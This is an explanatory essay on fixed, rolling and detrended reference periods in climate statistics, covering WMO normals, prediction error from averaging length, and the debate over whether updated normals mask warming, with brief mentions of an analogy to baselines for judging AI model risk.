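# Fixed and rolling reference periods in climate statistics, and what they suggest for monitoring AI risk

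## What a climate reference period is

A climate reference period, also called a base period, is a span of past years whose average climatologists compare later weather with. When a forecaster calls a day 5 degrees warmer than normal, "normal" is the average for that date over a set of years, usually 1991–2020 at present. Climate agencies calculate how much the world has warmed by subtracting the average of a different, often much older, set of years from recent temperatures. Choosing different reference years changes these figures, even though the measured temperatures stay the same. Companies that build AI face a similar choice when they judge how much risk a new model adds.

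### Anomalies and normals

An anomaly is an observed value minus the average for the reference period. If a town's Julys averaged 20 °C over the reference period and this July came to 21.5 °C, the anomaly is +1.5 °C. To compare like with like, ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, measures each month against the average for the same calendar month.

A climate normal is a thirty-year average of a weather variable for a place and time of year. To get a station's normal for January minimum temperature, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) averages the thirty January values from 1991 to 2020. According to its *U.S. Climate Normals*, NOAA first adjusts the data for changes in the station or its instruments and estimates missing months from nearby stations.

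For large areas, climatologists mostly report anomalies rather than temperatures, because temperature varies a great deal over short distances and anomalies vary much less. A mountaintop is colder than the valley below it, but a warm month is usually warmer than normal in both. In an example from NASA's *This is How Scientists Measure Global Temperature*, when Denver is 2 degrees warmer than normal, so is Bear Peak, a summit 40 miles away. James Hansen and Sergei Lebedeff, who built NASA's temperature record, found in 1987 that anomalies correlate strongly between places up to about 1,000 km apart. NASA's *Five-Year Average Global Temperature Anomalies from 1880 to 2010* gives this as the reason for using them. Analysts can therefore use the anomalies from one thermometer to represent a large region.

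That helps most where the station network has gaps. Stations are scarce in the Sahara, and in mountainous areas most are in inhabited valleys, as NOAA's *Background Information* points out. Stations also open and close. Suppose a valley station averages 15 °C, a summit station averages 5 °C, and both are 1 °C warmer than average one month. They read 16 °C and 6 °C, for a mean of 11 °C. If the summit station had closed, the mean would be 16 °C, but the mean anomaly would still be +1 °C. NOAA's *Anomalies vs. Temperature* makes the same point with five neighbouring stations, the coolest of them at Mt. Mitchell.

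Changes in the global average temperature are known much more precisely than the temperature itself. NASA put 2025 at 1.19 °C above the 1951–1980 average, but NASA's *World of Change* gives that average as 14 °C with an uncertainty of several tenths of a degree. RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, compared several reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a forecasting model. Their global means for 1981–2010 ranged from 287.2 to 287.7 kelvin, a little over 14 °C. Plotting them as anomalies from a common period narrowed the disagreement, though a significant spread remained. Scientists can measure warming without resolving the half-degree difference, because subtracting the reference average removes any error that is the same every year.

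### Why thirty years

The word "normal" entered the meteorological literature in 1840. In 1872 the International Meteorological Committee resolved to compile averages over a uniform period so that meteorologists could compare stations, and in 1935 its Warsaw conference recommended 1901–1930 as the worldwide standard (Trewin, 2007, *The Role of Climatological Normals in a Changing Climate*).

The thirty-year length is a historical convention and does not come from the physics of climate. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is the United Nations agency that now sets the rules for normals. In its guidelines on calculating them, it says the length was chosen mainly because only thirty years of data were available when meteorologists first recommended it (WMO, 2017). The US National Weather Service gives the reason as "History, tradition, and WMO requirements", and adds that 1901–1930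 was the longest period for which most countries had reliable records.

In *Normals history* (Conner, Kunkel and colleagues, 2012), an email exchange, American climatologists gave several other explanations for the thirty-year length. Kelly Redmond remembered a well-documented compromise among many factors, but didn't have the documents to hand. Xiaomao Lin, who was unsure, thought that the length was originally 35 years, to match a supposed climate cycle associated with Eduard Brückner, and was then shortened to thirty for easier computation. Marina Timofeyeva had always assumed that it came from the statistical rule of thumb that thirty is a decent sample size. WMO's account looks the most likely, and the dates fit, since only three complete decades from 1901 were available by the 1935 conference. It doesn't rule out Redmond's version, since people short of data could still have weighed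 other factors, and Trewin mentions much international discussion before the choice.

WMO's *It's warmer than average. But what is average?* explains that climate averages cover a long period because weather varies naturally from year to year. To test how long the period should be, Trewin took Australian station data and averaged the last year before 1991, then the last two, and so on up to thirty, and compared each average with the actual mean for 1991–2000. For all the surface variables, the error was largest with a single year, then fell and levelled off, generally at somewhere between 10 and 15 years. Rainfall may need a longer period. In the email exchange, Ned Guttman put the best length for prediction at five to seven years for temperature and over fifty for precipitation. Thirty years is a workable convention, though it is longer than necessary for predicting temperature.

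### A benchmark and a forecast

People use normals for two purposes, which NOAA calls "ruler" and "predictor". As a ruler, a normal is a benchmark for judging whether this month was warm or last winter was wet. As a predictor, it is an implicit forecast, because people take the average of the last few decades as the best available guess at the next season. NOAA's *Understanding Climate Normals* lists farmers who plan around the average dates of first and last frost, local governments that budget for snow ploughs and road salt, and travellers deciding what to pack.

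In a stable climate, one period can serve both purposes. If the underlying average never changes, any long enough stretch of years has roughly the same average, and an old average is as good as a new one for predicting next year. For most of a century, climatologists believed the climate was stable in this sense. Trewin describes the dominant view as being that climate was essentially constant over decades and centuries, and that differences between periods resulted from sampling. As late as 1967, a working group of WMO's climatology commission wrote of fluctuations around a long-term average.

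Climate averages serve as both benchmarks and forecasts, and when the climate is warming, one reference period can't do both well. A benchmark should stay fixed, so that agencies don't have to recalculate their datasets every ten years and a year once called above average doesn't become below average when the period is updated. A forecast should use recent data, because the recent past resembles the near future more closely than the distant past does. WMO concluded that the two purposes now have "mutually inconsistent" requirements, and since 2015 it has asked for two sets of averages. The climatological standard normal covers the latest thirty years ending in a year that ends in 0, now 1991–2020. The reference normal stays at 1961–1990, for assessing long-term climate change.

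As the climate warms, an old normal predicts temperatures less accurately than a recent one, though in Trewin's data the difference is small at first. When he predicted the years 2001–2003 from averages ending in 1990 and from averages ending in 2000, the newer ones did better by around 0.1 °C for maximum temperature. The difference grows with the age of the normal for as long as the warming continues. Trewin cites a study of US temperatures by Huang and colleagues (1996), who found that once a whole network uses a single averaging length, anything from 10 to 30 years predicts about equally well. Almost all the improvement over the standard normal came from updating more often, rather than from averaging fewer years.

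### Four kinds of baseline

Analysts use several kinds of baseline to deal with a changing climate. A fixed baseline keeps the same reference period as time passes. A rolling baseline moves forward. It is called periodically updated if it moves in steps, for example every ten years, and shifting if it moves every year, for example to the preceding thirty years. With a detrended baseline, the analyst estimates the long-term trend, subtracts it from the data, and then compares what is left with a reference period. Most of these names come from *Baseline matters* (2025), a paper on marine heatwaves by Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues. Other authors use the terms more loosely, and some call a detrended baseline a shifting one.

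An invented town makes the differences concrete. Suppose that it warms by exactly 0.02 °C a year, and that its weather repeats every three years: one year 0.5 °C above the trend, one on the trend, one 0.5 °C below. The ups and downs cancel over any thirty years, which keeps the averages simple. They are 10.00 °C for 1961–1990, 10.20 °C for 1971–2000, 10.40 °C for 1981–2010 and 10.60 °C for 1991–2020. Here are four of the town's years, in °C:

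| | 1995 (warm year) | 2005 (on trend) | 2015 (cool year) | 2025 (warm year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed temperature | 10.89 | 10.59 | 10.29 | 11.49 |
| Anomaly, fixed baseline (1961–1990) | +0.89 | +0.59 | +0.29 | +1.49 |
| Anomaly, periodically updated baseline (latest normal at the time) | +0.89 | +0.39 | −0.11 | +0.89 |
| Anomaly, shifting baseline (preceding thirty years) | +0.81 | +0.31 | −0.19 | +0.81 |
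| Anomaly, detrended baseline | +0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 | +0.50 |

Both 1995 and 2025 were 0.5 °C warmer than the trend, but the town had warmed by 0.60 °C in between. Only the fixed baseline shows 2025 as 0.60 °C warmer than 1995. The other three show the two years as equally warm, which is right for judging how unusual each year was in its own time but wrong for judging whether the town is warming. The choice of baseline can also change the sign of the result, since 2015 was warmer than the 1961–1990 average but cooler than the normal in force at the time.

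The shifting baseline doesn't remove the warming completely, either. In 2005, an ordinary year for its time, the anomaly is still +0.31 °C, because the midpoint of the preceding thirty years lies fifteen and a half years back and the town has warmed by 0.31 °C since then. With the periodically updated baseline, the lag grows from 0.31 °C in the first year after an update to 0.49 °C in the tenth, then drops back at the next update. Rigal, Azaïs and Ribes (2018) warn of this kind of error in *Estimating daily climatological normals in a changing climate*, where they write that thirty-year averages may produce strongly biased normals.

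Detrending gives the cleanest row in the table, but only because the town's trend is known exactly. With real data, analysts have to estimate the trend by fitting a line or curve or by averaging many runs of a climate model, and any error in the estimate carries over into the anomalies. Detrending also removes only the change in the average. If the weather becomes more variable as well as warmer, a shifting baseline absorbs some of the added variability, as Smith and colleagues point out, but a detrended one does not.

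### Converting between fixed periods

Switching from one fixed reference period to another changes every anomaly in a series by the same amount. If a year's temperature is T and the averages over the two periods are P and Q, the year's anomalies are T − P and T − Q. The second equals the first plus P − Q, which doesn't depend on T and so is the same for every year. The switch therefore doesn't change the difference between any two years or the slope of any trend line.

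In the invented town, changing the reference period from 1961–1990 to 1991–2020 subtracts 0.60 °C from every anomaly in the fixed row. The four values become +0.29, −0.01, −0.31 and +0.89 °C, and 2025 is still 0.60 °C warmer than 1995. That difference is missing from the periodically updated row only because each of its four columns used a different normal.

In NASA's data, 2024 was 1.28 °C above the 1951–1980 average and 1.47 °C above the 1850–1900 average, so the constant difference between the two baselines is 0.19 °C. Adding this to the 2025 figure of 1.19 °C above the 1951–1980 average puts that year about 1.38 °C above the 1850–1900 average. Columbia University's *Monthly and Annual Temperature Tables* cover one global series on two base periods, 1880–1920 and 1951–1980, and the warmest years must rank in the same order on both.

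The constant used to convert between reference periods depends on the region and the calendar month. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, marks the global-average offsets for several common periods on a chart, *Global warming over the instrumental period*, so that readers can convert between them. The CGIAR Climate Data Hub, a resource from an agricultural research network, converts a projection of 2.0 °C above 1995–2014 to 2.85 °C above 1850–1900 by adding the 0.85 °C that the world warmed between those periods. It warns against using the same 0.85 °C for Africa, which has warmed faster than the world as a whole. For monthly anomalies, each calendar month has its own constant, since Januaries and Julys may have warmed by different amounts.

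Because changing the reference period does not change the trend, agencies have been free to choose fixed periods for reasons of history and convenience. NASA still uses 1951–1980, the latest three decades when its scientists began their temperature analysis around 1980. They followed the US National Weather Service in using three decades to define normal. NASA also gives the reason that many of today's adults grew up in those years and can remember them. WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* still recommends the fixed period 1961–1990 for tracking climate change, even as weather services update their normals. NOAA uses two periods for the same global dataset. Its maps show anomalies relative to 1991–2020, in line with WMO's policy, and its global time series shows them relative to the whole twentieth century, which NOAA considers more familiar to the public.

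## Why weather services moved to the 1991–2020 normals

Until 2015, WMO's regulations gave weather services a new official normal only once every thirty years. The normals covered the separate periods 1901–1930, 1931–1960 and 1961–1990, and the next was to cover 1991–2020. Under those rules, a service would have compared the weather of 2020 with the average for 1961–1990, a period centred on the mid-1970s.

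In 1956 WMO recommended using the most recent thirty years ending in a year divisible by 10, which then meant 1921–1950. But as Trewin pointed out in 2007, it had never changed the definition in its Technical Regulations to match. According to WMO's *Scientists urge more frequent updates of 30-year climate baselines* (2014), many weather services had moved to 1981–2010 on their own initiative while the official normal was still 1961–1990, and comparisons between countries had become inconsistent. In the invented town of the previous section, the averages for those two periods differ by 0.40 °C. If the town lay on a border between a country using the older period and one using the newer, their weather services could have reported anomalies 0.4 °C apart for the same year.

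In July 2014, WMO's Commission for Climatology met in Heidelberg and proposed the current system, which pairs a standard normal with a fixed reference normal. The World Meteorological Congress adopted it the following year as Resolution 16. The commission wanted to keep 1961–1990 as the fixed period until there is "a compelling scientific case for changing it".

WMO's main reason was the conflict between using normals as a benchmark and using them to forecast. Its guidelines accept that updating every year would give the best predictions, but WMO judged this impractical for many countries. Trewin had also listed things a normal needs besides accuracy, such as one period for a whole network and an averaging period that seems logical to the public, and had warned against assuming that accuracy should come first. Updating every ten years is a compromise that also lets new stations into the normals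 sooner. This matters because only 16% of the Australian stations with any temperature measurements in 1961–1990 had enough of them for a 1961–1990 normal.

### The American update of 2021

The United States published its 1991–2020 normals in May 2021. NCEI, the branch of NOAA that calculates them, put the average temperature of the contiguous states at 53.3 °F, up from 52.8 °F for 1981–2010, a rise of 0.5 °F (about 0.3 °C). The change looks small because the two periods share twenty of their thirty years. The new normals replaced 1981–1990 with 2011–2020, so the difference between those two decades must have been three times as large, or about 1.5 °F.

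Temperature normals fell in the Northern Plains and the Upper Midwest, especially in spring. Climate Central, a climate research and news organisation, reports that winter or spring normals in parts of this region fell by as much as 0.7 °F, while every season warmed by 0.4 to 0.7 °F on average across the contiguous states. A 0.7 °F fall in a thirty-year average implies that the season was about 2 °F cooler in 2011–2020 than in 1981–1990, the decade it replaced. One unusual decade can therefore move the average against the long-term trend. *Climate change and the 1991-2020 U.S. Climate Normals* (2021), a NOAA explainer, compares ten successive sets of American normals with the twentieth-century average. In the latest set, almost the whole country is above that average. Rainfall normals fell in the Southwest and rose across much of the country east of the Rocky Mountains.

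The people who wanted newer normals mostly had decisions to make about the near future. Energy companies use normals to forecast peak demand, and farmers use them to choose crops and planting dates. WMO also names water managers and winegrowers, and NCEI adds building designers and construction firms. If a gas company's "normal" winter is too cold for today's climate, the company will overestimate how much gas its customers need, and a regulator who uses that estimate to set prices will get them wrong. In slides on NOAA's search for alternatives, Arguez describes the basic difficulty, which is that normals are calculated from past data but used to plan ahead. Arguez also traces the renewed interest partly to a 2006 letter from Cascade Natural Gas, a utility.

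A gas company that forecasts from outdated normals will expect temperatures that are too cold. Some scientists object that updating the normals makes warming harder to see, but their objection concerns the use of normals as a benchmark, not for forecasting.

### How many years to average

Forecasters can use an average of past years to predict next year. Including more years makes the average less sensitive to a few freak years, but more out of date if the climate is warming. Statisticians call this a bias–variance trade-off, and a simple formula describes it when the trend is steady.

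Suppose that a station warms by b degrees a year, and that individual years scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of σ. The forecaster averages the last N years to estimate next year's expected temperature, meaning the point on the trend line before any random scatter. If the scatter in one year is unrelated to the scatter in the next, averaging N years reduces its variance to σ²/N. The midpoint of those years lies (N + 1)/2 years before next year, so the average is too cool by b(N + 1)/2. Squaring this and adding the variance gives

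expected squared error = σ²/N + b²(N + 1)²/4.

Take σ = 0.8 °C and b = 0.03 °C a year, which is 0.3 °C a decade. The errors, in squared degrees, are:

| Years averaged | Error from scatter | Error from warming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.128 | 0.008 | 0.136 |
| 11 | 0.058 | 0.032 | 0.091 |
| 15 | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.099 | 0.131 |
| 30 | 0.021 | 0.216 | 0.238 |

An average over 11 years has the smallest squared error. A thirty-year average has well over twice as much, nearly all of it from warming. Without a trend, only the error in the scatter column would remain, and a longer average would always be better.

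The best length depends only on the ratio of σ to b, so no single length is right for all variables and places. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives N²(N + 1) = 2σ²/b², so doubling the scatter lengthens the best average by about 60%. The studies of station records that Trewin reviewed found best lengths of 5 to 20 years for temperatures in India, 5 to 15 years in the United States, and about 11 years for a measure of heating demand in Illinois.

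Under the old regulations, a normal would have stayed in use until the thirtieth year after its reference period ended. By the same formula, it would then have been 1.34 °C too cool at this rate of warming. With the ten-year updates adopted in 2015, the error grows from 0.47 °C to 0.74 °C before each update.

In the table, 11-year averages predict much better than thirty-year averages, but WMO found, from Trewin's Australian tests, that 10 to 12 years predict about as well as thirty. The difference is partly because Australia was warming more slowly. With σ at 0.8 °C, the 11-year and thirty-year averages predict equally well when the trend is about 0.013 °C a year. Australia's average maximum temperature rose by 0.11 °C between the 1961–1990 and 1971–2000 normals, or 0.011 °C a year. The two rates are of the same order, but the comparison is rough because the 0.8 °C is an assumption and Trewin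 was predicting a decade rather than a single year.

Trewin tested the averages against actual weather, which varies randomly from year to year in ways no average of past years can predict. In the example, this scatter adds 0.64 to the squared error of every row, so the typical miss falls only from 0.94 °C with thirty years to 0.85 °C with eleven. The gain is modest for a single year, but the error from warming is always in the same direction. Someone who relies on a cool normal for ten winters will therefore expect temperatures that are too low in most of them.

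### Better estimates of today's climate

Livezey, Vinnikov and colleagues (2007) made the strongest criticism of the thirty-year normal in *Estimation and Extrapolation of Climate Normals and Climatic Trends*. They wrote that thirty-year normals, even when updated every decade, were "no longer generally useful" for the planning and design work they were meant for. Their error formula extends the one above to predictions more than one year ahead and accounts for the tendency of warm years to follow warm years.

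They set the limit at a squared error of 0.25σ². This is a convention from statistical meteorology, which they adopted because they had no calculation of users' losses from errors. In the example, the thirty-year average exceeds the limit with a squared error of 0.37σ², while the 11-year average is within it at 0.14σ². Where the trend was 0.05σ a year, a rate that winter temperatures in parts of the western United States had reached, a thirty-year normal had a squared error of at least 0.56σ² on the day its period ended and more than 1.5σ² ten years later. Where the trend was 0.01σ a year, the error was no more than 0.15σ² even after ten years, and the best averaging length was close to thirty years. Their verdict therefore holds for places with moderate or strong trends.

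An optimal climate normal averages the most recent years, with the number of years chosen to minimize prediction error. The US Climate Prediction Center, which issues seasonal forecasts, had been using this method with fixed lengths of 10 years for temperature and 15 for precipitation. Livezey and colleagues recommended choosing the length separately for each record. The method is robust because it doesn't require estimating next year's position on a trend line, but it still lags behind the trend. When the trend is very strong, even the best average, only six or seven years long, has an error near or above the limit.

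The alternative is to estimate the trend and extend it. Livezey and colleagues proposed a "hinge", a line that stays flat from 1940 to 1975 and then rises or falls at a constant rate. They chose this shape because global temperature had changed little between about 1940 and the mid-1970s and had risen roughly in a straight line since. The flat years help fix the starting point of the slope. Without them, a couple of unusual winters near the start can tilt the whole line. The winters of 1976/77 and 1977/78 were unusually warm in the western United States and set cold records in the east, so straight lines that start in those years understate warming in the west and overstate it in the east.

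The hinge came out of a failed forecast for the strong El Niño winter of 1997/98. The Climate Prediction Center concluded afterwards that its forecast for the west had been too cold entirely because it left out the warming climate, and it used the hinge for the next two winters. Livezey and colleagues later tested the method on 2,500 simulated temperature series for each setting. The hinge had a smaller error than a straight line at every lead time up to ten years. When each year's scatter was independent of the last, the hinge stayed within their error limit for 14 years ahead, while a thirty-year straight line stayed within it for 7. These simulations assumed that the climate follows a hinge. In the Sierra Nevada and north-central Montana, winter temperatures seemed to have levelled off after an earlier rise. A ten-year average gave a lower estimate for 2005 in those areas than the hinge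 did, and the hinge was too warm if the levelling was real rather than chance.

Proietti and Giovannelli (2025), in *On the Estimation of Climate Normals and Anomalies*, correct for only part of the trend. They start with an ordinary average for each calendar month and add a second set of weights that sum to zero, positive for recent years and negative for old ones. Adding these weights in full removes the lag but makes the estimate depend heavily on the last few years, and so on their random scatter. Proietti and Giovannelli therefore multiply the correction by a number between 0 and 1, and choose this number and the length of the record together to minimise the expected squared error.

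The station with σ = 0.8 °C and b = 0.03 °C a year allows a direct comparison of all these methods. These are the expected squared errors when each one estimates a year's position on the trend:

| Method | Squared error (°C²) |
|---|---|
| Thirty-year average, ten years after it ends | 0.56 |
| Thirty-year average, updated every year | 0.24 |
| 11-year average, updated every year | 0.09 |
| Straight line through the last thirty years | 0.09 |
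| Thirty-year average with three-quarters of the trend correction | 0.07 |
| Hinge, with 36 flat years and thirty years of warming | 0.07 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first two steps, updating every year and shortening the average. The more elaborate methods add little, even though the example is set up in their favour. Its trend is perfectly straight, its earlier climate is perfectly flat, and the forecaster knows how large a correction to apply.

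Tests on real temperatures support the same conclusion. *Performance of Alternative "Normals" for Tracking Climate Changes* (Wilks and Livezey, 2013) compared eleven alternatives with an annually updated thirty-year average, using American temperatures for 2006–2012. A later summary, *Tracking Climate Change* (Livezey, 2014), named the hinge and a plain 15-year average as the most viable. On station records that analysts had corrected for moves and instrument changes, each was best in 5 of the 12 combinations of region and season. On regional averages that still contained errors from such changes, the 15-year average won overwhelmingly. A likely reason is that the hinge uses data back to 1940, so an error in 1960 can distort it but not the 15-year average. The hinge had the smaller bias, as the 15-year average was generally too cold. But seven years is a short test, and Livezey had devised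 the hinge himself, so a tie on the corrected records is weak evidence for replacing a simple average with the hinge.

Some variables need almost no correction. Proietti and Giovannelli applied their method to 120 series of sea surface temperature from the part of the tropical Pacific that forecasters watch for El Niño, and to 228 series of Pacific winds. For the sea temperatures, the method gave on average a record of 29 years and a tenth of the trend correction, which is close to the usual thirty-year normal. For the winds, it gave the plain thirty-year average in only 3 of the 228 cases. At the strictest of the three settings they tried, anomalies from the standard method still contained a drifting level in 55% of the wind series, against 3.5% with the new method. The case for replacing thirty-year normals therefore has to be made separately for each variable, starting with whether it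 has a trend.

### What agencies use now

Most weather services have adopted the standard normal. More than 140 countries contributed to the 1991–2020 collection, according to Meteorological Technology International's *WMO releases global update of climate data sets*. Several services also publish other estimates. NCEI released 15-year normals for 2006–2020 on the same day as the thirty-year ones, for users who need a more recent baseline. NOAA's *Supplemental Monthly Temperature Normals* offers seven different definitions of normal and recommends that users consider the whole range, which leaves the difficult choice to them.

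Some European services have gone further and now estimate the current climate from a trend line. Scherrer, de Valk and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating trends and the current climate mean in a changing climate*, argue that accelerating change rules out both traditional normals and long straight-line trends for a growing number of variables. They found local linear regression (LOESS) particularly promising. It fits a separate straight line around each year, giving nearby years the most weight, and takes the line's value for that year. These values form a smooth curve that can bend when the rate of warming changes, so analysts don't have to choose a hinge year such as 1975. The fit is less steady for the latest year, the one users care about most, because there are no later data.

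Scherrer, de Valk and colleagues reported in *Estimating the current climate mean state at regional to local scales* (2022) that the Dutch weather service was already using LOESS. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss service, now takes the last point of its trend line as the current climate because of the lag in the formula above. An average over 1991–2020, or over the last twenty years, describes a climate 10 to 15 years out of date and so understates the total warming. Using the trend line, MeteoSwiss estimates that the Swiss climate of 2024 was 2.9 °C warmer than the 1871–1900 average, with a range of 2.6 to 3.3 °C. But its *Climate monitor* still compares each month with the 1991–2020 normal. The two comparisons use different baselines, so a reader who confuses them could think that Switzerland has warmed by a few tenths of a degree or by nearly three degrees.

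To prevent this kind of confusion, WMO strongly recommends that weather services prominently state the exact reference period and publish an explanatory note whenever they update it.

### Drought and the case for long records

Recent normals are less suited to monitoring drought, which depends on rare dry years rather than on the average. Australia's definitions of drought use the fifth and tenth percentiles of rainfall. Rainfall is below the fifth percentile in only one year in twenty. Australian climatologists calculate the fifth percentile from the full record since 1900, and WMO gives this as an example of when to use more than thirty years of data.

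Thirty years contain, on average, only one and a half years below the true fifth percentile. If the years are independent, the chance that a thirty-year period contains none is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. With 120 years, the chance drops to about 0.2%. An agency whose record contains no such year has no direct evidence of how dry a one-in-twenty year is. WMO also suggests fitting a smooth curve to the thirty years and reading the percentile from it, so that every year contributes to the estimate. This helps, although Trewin cites research in which the usual curve, the gamma distribution, misjudged how often extreme rainfall occurs.

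Rainfall also swings between wet and dry decades. In NOAA's comparison of successive normals, the American Southwest was much wetter than its twentieth-century average in 1901–1930 and 1911–1940, mostly drier in the next four periods, much wetter again in 1971–2000 and 1981–2010, and drier in 1991–2020. A drought threshold based on the latest thirty years would have risen and fallen with these swings. The 2021 update would have made the same dry year look less severe than it did under the 1981–2010 normals.

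The weakness of a long record is that rainfall may have changed permanently since most of it was made. If annual rainfall follows a bell curve and its average has since fallen by half a standard deviation, rainfall will drop below the old fifth percentile in about 13% of years. If the average has instead risen by the same amount, this will happen in only 1.6% of years, and the agency may fail to flag a year that is badly dry by current standards. Changes of this size are realistic. Livezey and colleagues found many cases, across American regions and seasons, in which the normal for temperature or precipitation had shifted by one to three standard deviations in thirty years. One of the clearest was an increase in autumn precipitation in the south-central states.

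A long record is better where rainfall varies without a clear trend, because the extra years make the threshold much more reliable. If there is a strong trend, a water manager deciding how much a reservoir can supply over the next few years needs odds based on recent years, even if thirty years give only a rough estimate.

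## Whether updated normals hide the warming trend

Climate scientists disagreed about the 1991–2020 American normals when NOAA released them in May 2021. Some welcomed the update as useful to planners and farmers. Michael Mann of Pennsylvania State University said in the Los Angeles Times article *America's new normal* that adjusting the normal every ten years "perverts the meaning of 'normal' and 'normalizes' away climate change". Mann prefers a constant baseline, such as NASA's 1951–1980. Kathie Dello, North Carolina's state climatologist, found it odd to call the new averages normals because the period was "anything but normal climate-wise".

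Özden Terli, a weather presenter on the German television network ZDF, also objected, in Inside Climate News' *NOAA's 'New Normals' Climate Data Raises Questions About What's Normal*. Terli said that calling a temperature 0.2 °C above the new normal "kind of hides some of the previous warming". Stefan Rahmstorf of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research said that shifting baselines "obscure climate change". Tobias Schad, a meteorologist in Berlin, feared that small departures from the new normal would reassure people and be exploited by climate deniers.

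Some of these complaints are only about the word "normal". Robert Rohde of Berkeley Earth, a group that analyses temperature records, doesn't think a thirty-year baseline is "inherently terrible" but dislikes the name. Rick Thoman of the University of Alaska would replace "normal" with something like "recent average". A new name would satisfy Dello, but Mann, Terli and Rahmstorf would still object because the anomalies would stay the same.

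Their argument needs three premises:

1. People read the anomaly as the amount by which the climate has changed.
2. Updating the normal moves past warming out of the anomaly and into the normal.
3. People see no other figure that would tell them how much the climate has warmed.

If all three premises are true, people will think the climate has warmed less than it has. The premise about updating can be shown by arithmetic, but the other two need evidence because they are about audiences and the news they get.

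### How the trend disappears

The midpoint of the preceding thirty years is 15.5 years before the current year. If a place warms by b degrees every year, without random weather, its anomaly relative to the average of those thirty years is therefore always 15.5b, and a chart of the anomalies is a flat line. At 0.2 °C a decade, the anomaly is 0.31 °C in 2021 and still 0.31 °C in 2121, when the place is 2 °C warmer.

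With ten-year updates, the anomaly follows a sawtooth between 15.5b and 24.5b. Here is the invented town from the first section, without its year-to-year weather, in °C:

| | 2021 | 2030 | 2031 | 2040 | 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 10.91 | 11.09 | 11.11 | 11.29 | 11.31 |
| Normal in force | 10.60 | 10.60 | 10.80 | 10.80 | 11.00 |
| Anomaly from that normal | +0.31 | +0.49 | +0.31 | +0.49 | +0.31 |
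| Anomaly from 1961–1990 | +0.91 | +1.09 | +1.11 | +1.29 | +1.31 |

The town warms by 0.02 °C between 2030 and 2031, but its anomaly falls by 0.18 °C. It warms by 0.40 °C between 2021 and 2041, but its anomaly is the same in both years.

The last update produced a drop like this in the global figures. Axios' *2020 ties 2016 as warmest year on record* reported that the European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service, which ECMWF runs, put 2020 at 0.6 °C above the 1981–2010 average and around 1.25 °C above 1850–1900. A year later, ECMWF's *Review of 2021 climate places it among seven warmest on record* put 2021 at 0.3 °C above the 1991–2020 average and 1.1–1.2 °C above 1850–1900. Anyone who compared the 0.6 °C and 0.3 °C figures without checking the reference periods would have thought that the world had cooled by 0.3 °C in a year. Measured from 1850–1900, it had cooled by only about 0.1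 °C, and the other 0.2 °C came from the change of normals. The figures are rounded, but that is also the step between the town's successive normals.

### A measure of speed

Real warming isn't perfectly steady, but the result doesn't depend on that. Proietti and Giovannelli show that the anomaly from a running average is a weighted combination of past year-on-year changes, with weights that decline in a straight line. Their running average includes the current year. For a baseline of the preceding thirty years, the same algebra gives

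anomaly = D₁ + (29/30)D₂ + (28/30)D₃ + … + (1/30)D₃₀,

where D₁ is the change from last year to this year, D₂ is the change in the year before that, and so on. To see why, compare this year with each of the past thirty years in turn. The difference from last year is D₁, the difference from two years ago is D₁ + D₂, and the difference from thirty years ago is the sum of all thirty changes. The anomaly is the average of these thirty differences. D₁ appears in all of them, D₂ in twenty-nine and D₃₀ in only one.

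The formula no longer contains the temperature itself, so two places with the same thirty changes have the same anomaly, even if one had warmed by 3 °C before those changes began and the other hadn't warmed at all. The weights add up to 15.5, so the anomaly is again 15.5b when every change is b.

An anomaly from a shifting baseline therefore measures how fast the climate has been warming, and apart from random weather it rises only if the warming speeds up. If the town's warming increased from 0.02 to 0.03 °C a year, the anomaly would climb from 0.31 to about 0.47 °C over thirty years and then stay there. If the warming slowed to 0.01 °C a year, the anomaly would fall to about 0.23 °C in the first ten years, while the town warmed by another 0.10 °C. If the warming stopped, the anomaly would fall to zero over thirty years, even though the town had not cooled. Someone who mistook the anomaly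 for total warming would conclude that the town had cooled.

The speed of warming is useful to know, and a single figure against a fixed baseline doesn't show it. But readers need to know whether a figure measures the speed of warming or the total. The same applies to any baseline that moves with what is being measured, including one that AI developers reset with each new model.

### An alarm set at 1 °C

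The difference matters most when an agency sets a threshold for the anomaly. Suppose an alarm sounds when the anomaly reaches 1 °C, and the climate warms by 0.2 °C a decade. With a fixed baseline, the alarm sounds 50 years after the midpoint of the baseline period. The town's 1961–1990 baseline has its midpoint in the mid-1970s, so the alarm would sound in the mid-2020s.

With a shifting baseline, steady warming of 0.2 °C a decade keeps the anomaly at 0.31 °C, so an alarm set at 1 °C never goes off. The anomaly is 15.5 times the annual warming rate, so it would reach 1 °C only if the climate warmed by about 0.65 °C a decade, more than three times as fast. At 0.6 °C a decade, the climate could warm by 6 °C in a century without triggering the alarm.

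If the reference period is updated every ten years and the climate warms by 0.5 °C a decade, the anomaly passes 1 °C in the sixth year after the reference period ends. An alarm set at 1 °C then sounds for five years and stops at the next update, even though that year is hotter than any of the previous five.

Random weather will occasionally set off any of these alarms. In a climate that warms by 0.2 °C a decade, a year has to be 0.69 °C warmer than the trend to be 1 °C above the shifting baseline. If the weather doesn't become more variable, such years will be as common in the 2090s as in the 2020s, so the number of alarms won't reflect the warming. Marine scientists disagree about whether to count heatwaves against a shifting baseline.

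Whether an alarm should move with the updated normals depends on what it is for. Oysters, an example from Inside Climate News, need the salt content of their water to stay within narrow limits. Warmer weather evaporates more water and concentrates the salt. Thirty hot years don't change those limits, so an alarm that protects oysters has to use a fixed threshold.

Brown, Tarnavsky and Enenkel (2026), in *Decoding climate anomalies*, describe a similar problem with drought in Somalia. If an agency compares the coming season with the last five years, and three of those were very dry, the season will look extreme only if it is worse than an already low average. Governments and insurers use such thresholds to decide when to release money to farmers, so a baseline that includes recent droughts can delay or prevent a payment. A thirty-year baseline dilutes the three dry years, but Brown and colleagues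 point out that it also brings in long-term trends.

### What the normals still show

Updating the normals does make the warming trend somewhat less visible, and NOAA doesn't dispute this. Michael Palecki, who led the NOAA team that compiled the new normals, told Inside Climate News that they are not the best way to measure global warming and that using them "kind of mutes the signal a little bit". Palecki said a day that would have been exceptionally warm for the season in 1950 can look normal now "because we've moved the baseline".

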